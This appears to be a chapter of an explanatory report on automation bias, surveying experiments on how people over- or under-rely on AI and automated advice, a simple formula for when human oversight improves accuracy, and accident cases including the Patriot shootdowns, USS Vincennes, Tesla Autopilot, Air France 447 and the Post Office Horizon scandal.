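Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, objected to calling such behaviour complacency. He argued that someone with many things to watch should check one that rarely fails only occasionally, and will therefore miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. By this standard, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the system's record justifies, and a missed failure does not prove that they did.

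### Checking takes effort

Accepting a machine's answer often takes one click, while rejecting it creates more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work affects people's judgement. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure, and asked whether the figure was correct. They said an AI had extracted the figures, but they had prepared them themselves and planted errors. Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to say that it was wrong.

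Participants who had to supply the value objected less often. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, whether or not they had a good reason.

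A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It was only 75 pence, but trying harder may also not have been enough for participants who lacked the knowledge to recognise an error. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

### The machine's answer becomes an anchor

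In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked an unrelated question: what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries? People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. An AI's answer is usually relevant to the question, so moving towards it is often sensible, but people also move towards it when it is wrong.

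In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half of them. The new estimates were closer to the truth on average. In the researchers' statistical model of the new estimates, the expert's original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

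Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, but the AI's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist weights the two about equally, the revised estimate is 30%. A common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the pathologist would now send off a sample that contains too few, and the test could miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

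In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it the other way. The AI improved the estimates on average, but the experts who switched sides with it were wrong slightly more often than right. Some of these switches may be due to chance, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

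People also anchor on suggestions from other people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the effect of a suggestion from that of its source. They gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the suggestion was always three points off. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had.

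When the suggested grade was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. When the same grade supposedly came from an algorithm, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger. When the suggestion was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. The teachers corrected much of the algorithm's error, so they did not defer to it in general. Most of the error that remained was also there when the grade supposedly came from a colleague.

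It is unclear why only harsh grades had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict algorithm as competent. But the researchers asked about competence only after the grading, and on average teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations.

### Rare errors and missing evidence

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

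An operator checking a system that is right 99% of the time faces similar odds, although spotting a faulty recommendation is a different task from spotting a tool. In most experiments on automation bias, like the earlier ones on displays, the system makes too many errors for this effect to appear. Operators of a system that seldom fails may well miss a larger share of its errors than the participants did.

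Operators sometimes find out later whether the machine was right, and could learn from that. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn this way, in two online experiments with 223 people who reported working as doctors. Each saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

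The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

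In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 47.2 for the other group. Because they followed the label and gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, only six or seven in that group went untreated, and the doctors missed much of the evidence against the label. People often overrate useless treatments for illnesses that usually clear up anyway, even without an AI, so the labels can account only for the 20-point gap between the groups.

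Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have had good reason to follow the labels, since they knew nothing else about the disease and might have assumed that someone had tested the AI. These reasons would justify giving the drug according to the labels at first, but it is harder to see how they would justify the doctors' ratings after 60 patients.

### Does experience help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.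 The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

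Experience made little difference when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway.

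A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal with and without it.

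Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, at least when the operator is good at the task itself. An operator who learns the job with the machine always switched on may never acquire that protection, which fits Bainbridge's concern about fading skills.

### Doubting oneself

An operator who forms an opinion and then sees that the machine's answer differs must decide which is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 96% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 22.4% of cases, and the AI will be right in about six out of seven of those. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually give way. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50% without the doctor knowing, the doctor will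 be right in four out of five disagreements, and giving way will usually be a mistake.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

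Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that they got worse with each block of ten recordings. It was right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

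Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which a later section covers as a possible remedy. The researchers expected it to help people catch errors, and it also let them measure how well participants did without the AI.

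Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the fall, because the cognitive-forcing group's unassisted answers did not become significantly less accurate. Participants in this group often classified the sound correctly, then changed their answer to match the AI's. Their final accuracy in the last block was 52%, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Cognitive forcing did not help here, but with 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that it does harm.

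Only six of the 48 participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the cognitive-forcing group, people's confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did, although those answers were about as accurate as before.

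Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated accuracy of 96% may have led participants to blame themselves for their growing number of disagreements with the AI. They describe this finding as exploratory. Every participant saw the same figure, so the experiment cannot show whether a lower one, or none, would have made them more willing to doubt the AI. Real systems also rarely collapse within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

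Frequent disagreement was a warning. The doctor in the example above should expect to disagree with the AI in about two cases out of ten. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in about eight. But someone who judges each case separately, and each time concludes that the machine is probably right, may never count the disagreements.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject machine advice that they should accept. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Doctors may disregard good advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

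An AI can improve its users' results overall even if automation bias leads them to accept some of its errors. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% fewer readings to do. The AI presumably misled some of the radiologists, but its benefits were larger. Sánchez considers the evidence for such benefits stronger than the evidence for harm from overreliance, which comes from small studies or ones with weaker designs.

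There is also little direct evidence of how often doctors copy an AI's opinion in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs of copying in doctors' notes and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

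### The arithmetic of oversight

Whether oversight improves accuracy depends on how many wrong answers an operator corrects and how many right ones they overrule. For a yes-or-no task, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the operator overrules. The final answer is right if the machine was right and the operator left it alone, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of cases, or if the machine was wrong and the operator corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, *a*, gives the change that oversight makes:

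(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

Suppose an operator corrects half of a machine's errors and overrules 1% of its right answers. This operator raises the accuracy of a 90% accurate machine by 4.1 percentage points but lowers that of a 99% accurate machine by 0.49 points, because the better machine makes so few errors that the false overrides outnumber the corrections. The break-even point for this operator is a machine accuracy of about 98%. In general, oversight improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the operator overrules. At 99% accuracy, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one.

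This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often are not. When a machine calls a scan clear, an operator who doesn't notice that it has missed a cancer leaves the patient untreated, while an operator who wrongly overrules it gives a healthy person an unnecessary second scan. The next table assumes that the missed cancer is 20 times as bad as the unnecessary scan. It gives the results for the same operator on 1,000 scans that the machine has called clear, with the last column measured in unnecessary scans.

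| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers overruled | Change in correct answers | Net benefit if a missed error costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9 | +41 | +991 |
| 99% | 5 | 9.9 | −4.9 | +90.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 9.99 | −9.49 | about 0 |

At 99% accuracy, oversight is now worthwhile even though it produces more wrong answers in total. It would be worthwhile whenever a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a false override. For scans that the machine has flagged as cancer, a false override means dismissing a real cancer, while a correction only spares a healthy person a second scan. The same operator would do considerable harm by overruling the machine on those scans. The overall accuracy of a supervised system is therefore a poor guide to whether the supervision is worthwhile.

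The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but the experiments suggest that they change with the machine and the way people work with it. As a machine improves, its errors become rarer and operators have more reason to attend to other things, so *c* may fall. The two numbers can also change together. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply a correction, they corrected fewer wrong figures and overruled fewer right ones.

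In the first block of Schlicker's experiment, participants overruled the AI's right answers far more often than the assumed 1%. The AI was 90% accurate and the participants using it were 81% accurate, so their involvement lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. According to the formula, they overruled between 9.5% of the AI's right answers, if they corrected none of its errors, and 20.6%, if they corrected all of them. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so their accuracy of 58% is the share of its errors they corrected. The same people who had trusted the AI too little in the first block therefore trusted it too much in the last. General advice to be more sceptical might have helped them in the last block, but it would probably have worsened their results in the first.

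## What happened when operators over-trusted automation?

In experiments, researchers plant the machine's errors and nobody gets hurt, whereas accident investigators study real failures. They often have recordings of what the system displayed and testimony about what its operators thought. Kahn and colleagues use such cases to trace automation bias to three sources: the user (what people know about a system and how far they trust it), the technical design (what the system displays and how) and the organisation (its rules, training and priorities). To illustrate the organisation's role, they use two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, which have similar abilities but operate under different rules.

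### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

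John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies that found the Patriot missile system's automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft. The Army first instructed crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. The Army emerged from the war confident in the automatic mode, and by 2002 its guidance made that mode the default, as Kahn and colleagues report.

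On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

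The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

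The battery crew also had little to check the symbol against. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

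Sources disagree about how much the crew decided. The trade outlet Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a launch, but in automatic mode making the launchers ready was enough to cause one. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, this was a case of mode confusion,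 like the one suspected at Strasbourg.

Other accounts describe simpler over-trust. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database cites an official summary, according to which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 study from the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The remedy depends on which account is right. Clearer mode displays would help an officer who does not realise that his order will fire a missile, but not one who approves the system's recommendations without checking them.

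#### Why trust seemed reasonable

Patriot usually fired at real threats. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot units mistakenly shot down two of the aircraft. That was only about one error per 20,000 flights, but because there were so few real targets, the two errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements.

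The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. It also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which no one had fixed despite its poor performance in many exercises.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it detected, but that this information did not reach operators' training or procedures. The Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed routines instead of judging unclear situations. Routine postings also put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*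 (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

Afterwards Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He had warned the Army about over-reliance on automation in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument that the accidents were predictable. But a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

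According to an Army manual that Brookings cites, crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule might not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had not classified either as an aircraft. Trainees also learn to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

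### AEGIS and the USS Vincennes

AEGIS combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can also fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy prefers to leave decisions to people. Several trained sailors help to identify each radar contact, and a training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty. (The manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what sailors learned before the accident in 1988.)

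On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which airliners shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes of the data in the ship's computers. The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code.

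Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian, but the investigation contradicts this. AEGIS correctly reported the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and code, but it could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that.

The system's design contributed to the crew's first mistake. A sailor's separate IFF display briefly showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had pointed the query at the airfield, and the query did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. He announced an F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screen the commanders were watching. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard.

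In the last minute before launch, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was losing height and speeding towards the ship. The sailor's display would have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own display, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. He had first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

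A Navy medical team suggested that the sailor was affected by "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that does not fit. The pilots in the simulator study who remembered a sign of fire that had never been there made a similar mistake.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering warnings. But the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from AEGIS. The captain of the USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, judged the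 same aircraft harmless.

A policy of putting people first did not prevent the error. The crew had no particular distrust of AEGIS, but they listened to each other instead of reading their displays, and each person who repeated a mistake made it more convincing. The Patriot crew had accepted a wrong classification from the machine, whereas the Vincennes crew made the wrong classification themselves, even though AEGIS had data showing that they were wrong. Teaching the Vincennes crew to be more sceptical of computers would therefore have been the wrong lesson. Crowe recommended redesigning the displays so that the captain could see the vital facts, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, in one place.

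The investigation's obvious weakness is that the US military was judging its own conduct without Iran's evidence. Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters at the time.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary, but has little to do. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the system shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot in 2016. Although he knew as well as anyone what the company told its drivers, he admitted in an email that Kahn and colleagues quote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

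Joshua Brown, the driver who died, had posted a video of Autopilot apparently saving him from a collision with a truck. A few weeks later, a truck crossed in front of him on a Florida highway. Autopilot did not distinguish the truck's white trailer from the bright sky, and neither the car nor Brown braked. Breaking Defense notes that Tesla had advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Two federal agencies drew different conclusions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found no defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's over-reliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. During the 37 minutes Brown drove with Autopilot on, the car detected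 his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

NHTSA later opened a much larger investigation and agreed that the design was part of the problem. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. In at least 13 fatal crashes, foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. NHTSA had enough detail on 109 of the frontal collisions to work out what an attentive driver could have seen, and in 59 of these the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

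In December 2023, while that investigation was still open, Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks, and could suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. As Kahn and colleagues point out, it included no training, and drivers could decline some of the safety features. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the recall had worked.

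Kahn and colleagues use Tesla as their example of bias that comes from the user. NHTSA's findings fit the design category at least as well, since hundreds of inattentive drivers suggest that the product encourages inattention, even if any one of them may have been careless. The categories are more useful for deciding where to look for a remedy than for classifying accidents.

Juries have divided the blame in different ways. In 2023, two California juries found that Tesla was not liable for crashes in which the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had bent down to look for his phone, and testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. His foot was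 on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla maintained that the driver alone was at fault.

The dispute has since widened to what Tesla tells its customers. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the company had marketed its driver assistance misleadingly, in part through the name "Autopilot". Two months earlier, NHTSA had begun to investigate Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires a driver to supervise it, after reports that cars using it had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

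### Air France flight 447

Drivers using Autopilot failed to take over when the system had not prompted them to. On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over with no preparation. Their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without reliable airspeed readings, so it switched off and left two co-pilots in control.

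The same fault removed one of Airbus's hard limits. Without valid speeds, the computers no longer stopped the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalled. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The final report of the BEA, the French investigation authority, gives several reasons why they may have failed to recognise the stall, including a possible belief that they were flying too fast. The stall was also harder to recognise because the computers treated very low speed readings as invalid, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was flying most slowly. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings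 became valid and the warning started again. Kahn and colleagues add that a flurry of other alerts obscured what was happening.

The BEA found that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. They may therefore have lacked these skills from the start, although the crash is often cited as proof that automation erodes flying skills. Automation is still part of the explanation, because an airline has little reason to teach pilots something that the autopilot almost always does for them.

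Igor Cherepinsky, who worked on automated helicopters at the manufacturer Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers do not know how to handle a situation, they hand control back to a person, even one who may have no chance of success. The pilots of flight 447 did have a chance, because the speed readings recovered within about a minute and the aircraft would have flown on safely if the pilots had held its attitude and engine power steady. But they had to realise this within seconds of being surprised, at night and in turbulence.

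### The Post Office's Horizon system

Operators in the cases so far had minutes or seconds to act, but the people who trusted Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, had more than a decade. From 1999 the Post Office installed it in its branches, many of which belonged to self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon sometimes reported a shortfall in a branch's accounts. The subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for losses they had caused, and the Post Office demanded repayment. It also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

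The subpostmasters who operated the Horizon system often did not trust it. They called the helpline, checked their records and reported that the figures made no sense. Some were told that nobody else was having such problems. The Post Office's managers, investigators and lawyers trusted Horizon, and so did the courts, which presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could hardly supply such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records.

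Engineers had evidence that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, made errors. Notes from a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff record a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance, and a warning that news of it could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a lawyer advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

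In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more.

Kahn and colleagues' figure of 736 wrongful prosecutions is out of date. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 in the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025. Around 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and at least 13 may have killed themselves because of what happened. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always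 accurate".

Horizon contained no AI, and its engineers could find and explain individual bugs. In Burrell's terms, its opacity came from secrecy. The case broadens the meaning of over-trust, because the people who accepted the wrong output were not Horizon's operators and had a motive to accept it. If Horizon was unreliable, the Post Office would lose its prosecutions and have to repay the money.

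### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human can take the blame after such a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that operators of automated systems can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology and the companies behind it, even though the operators had little control over what the system did.

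Horizon fits this description best. The subpostmasters worked most closely with the system but could not inspect or correct it, and some went to prison while the Post Office defended its reputation. The case is unusual, however, because many of them had reported that the system was wrong, as operators should.

Flight 447 is one of Elish's examples. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the official investigators also criticised the training, the displays and the handling of earlier faults in the speed probes. Air France and Airbus stood trial for involuntary manslaughter, so the pilots were not the only ones blamed.

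The military cases fit less well. When the first findings about the Vincennes leaked, the sailors were blamed rather than AEGIS, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* indicates. But the sailors had misread correct data, so it was accurate to clear AEGIS of that error. The final report found nobody culpable, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the only reprimand. After the Tornado shootdown, US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

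In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database. The board's recommendation fits the pattern Elish describes, but the outcome does not.

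Tesla is the hardest case to judge. In 2023 a Los Angeles court sentenced a driver to probation for a crash on Autopilot that had killed two people, and nobody at the company faced charges. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, but a Tesla driver can brake at any moment. The objection is that people cannot stay attentive for hours while a car drives itself, so drivers have less control in practice than in law. The Miami jury accepted part of each argument when it held both the driver and the company responsible.

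Elish's concept is therefore a reason to check who has been blamed, but it cannot determine who should be. With the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing expected pilots to correct a fault in a system it had not told them about. An investigation that examined only the pilots' actions would have found only that they failed to correct it.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely see the errors that operators caught. But when the BEA investigated flight 447, it also examined 13 earlier flights on which Airbus aircraft of the same family had lost their speed readings while cruising. None of them crashed. Because other crews had survived the same problem, the training of flight 447's crew and the circumstances of that night look more important, and the sudden handover itself less important.

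No such comparison exists for the other systems. We know that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, but nobody has published a count of the false tracks that crews rejected. NHTSA counted crashes, not the occasions when a driver braked in time or Autopilot prevented a collision. Its figures show that some drivers stopped paying attention, but not whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Accident reports give examples of errors that operators failed to correct. To estimate *c* in the earlier formula, the share of errors that operators do correct, we also need a count of the errors they caught.

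Investigators also know the outcome when they judge an operator's decision. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer argued that he had enough evidence to stop the missile, and Hawley called this hindsight. The officer had to find that evidence among everything else on his displays before he knew it mattered.

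## Why can engineers not read off what a trained model does?

Engineers could trace the faults in the Therac-25 and Horizon to particular parts of the software. People had written every instruction in both programs, including the mistaken ones. A learned model contains no written instructions for recognising a tumour or refusing a loan. Its designers wrote the procedure that trained it, and the training produced the model's way of doing these tasks.

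### Training instead of writing

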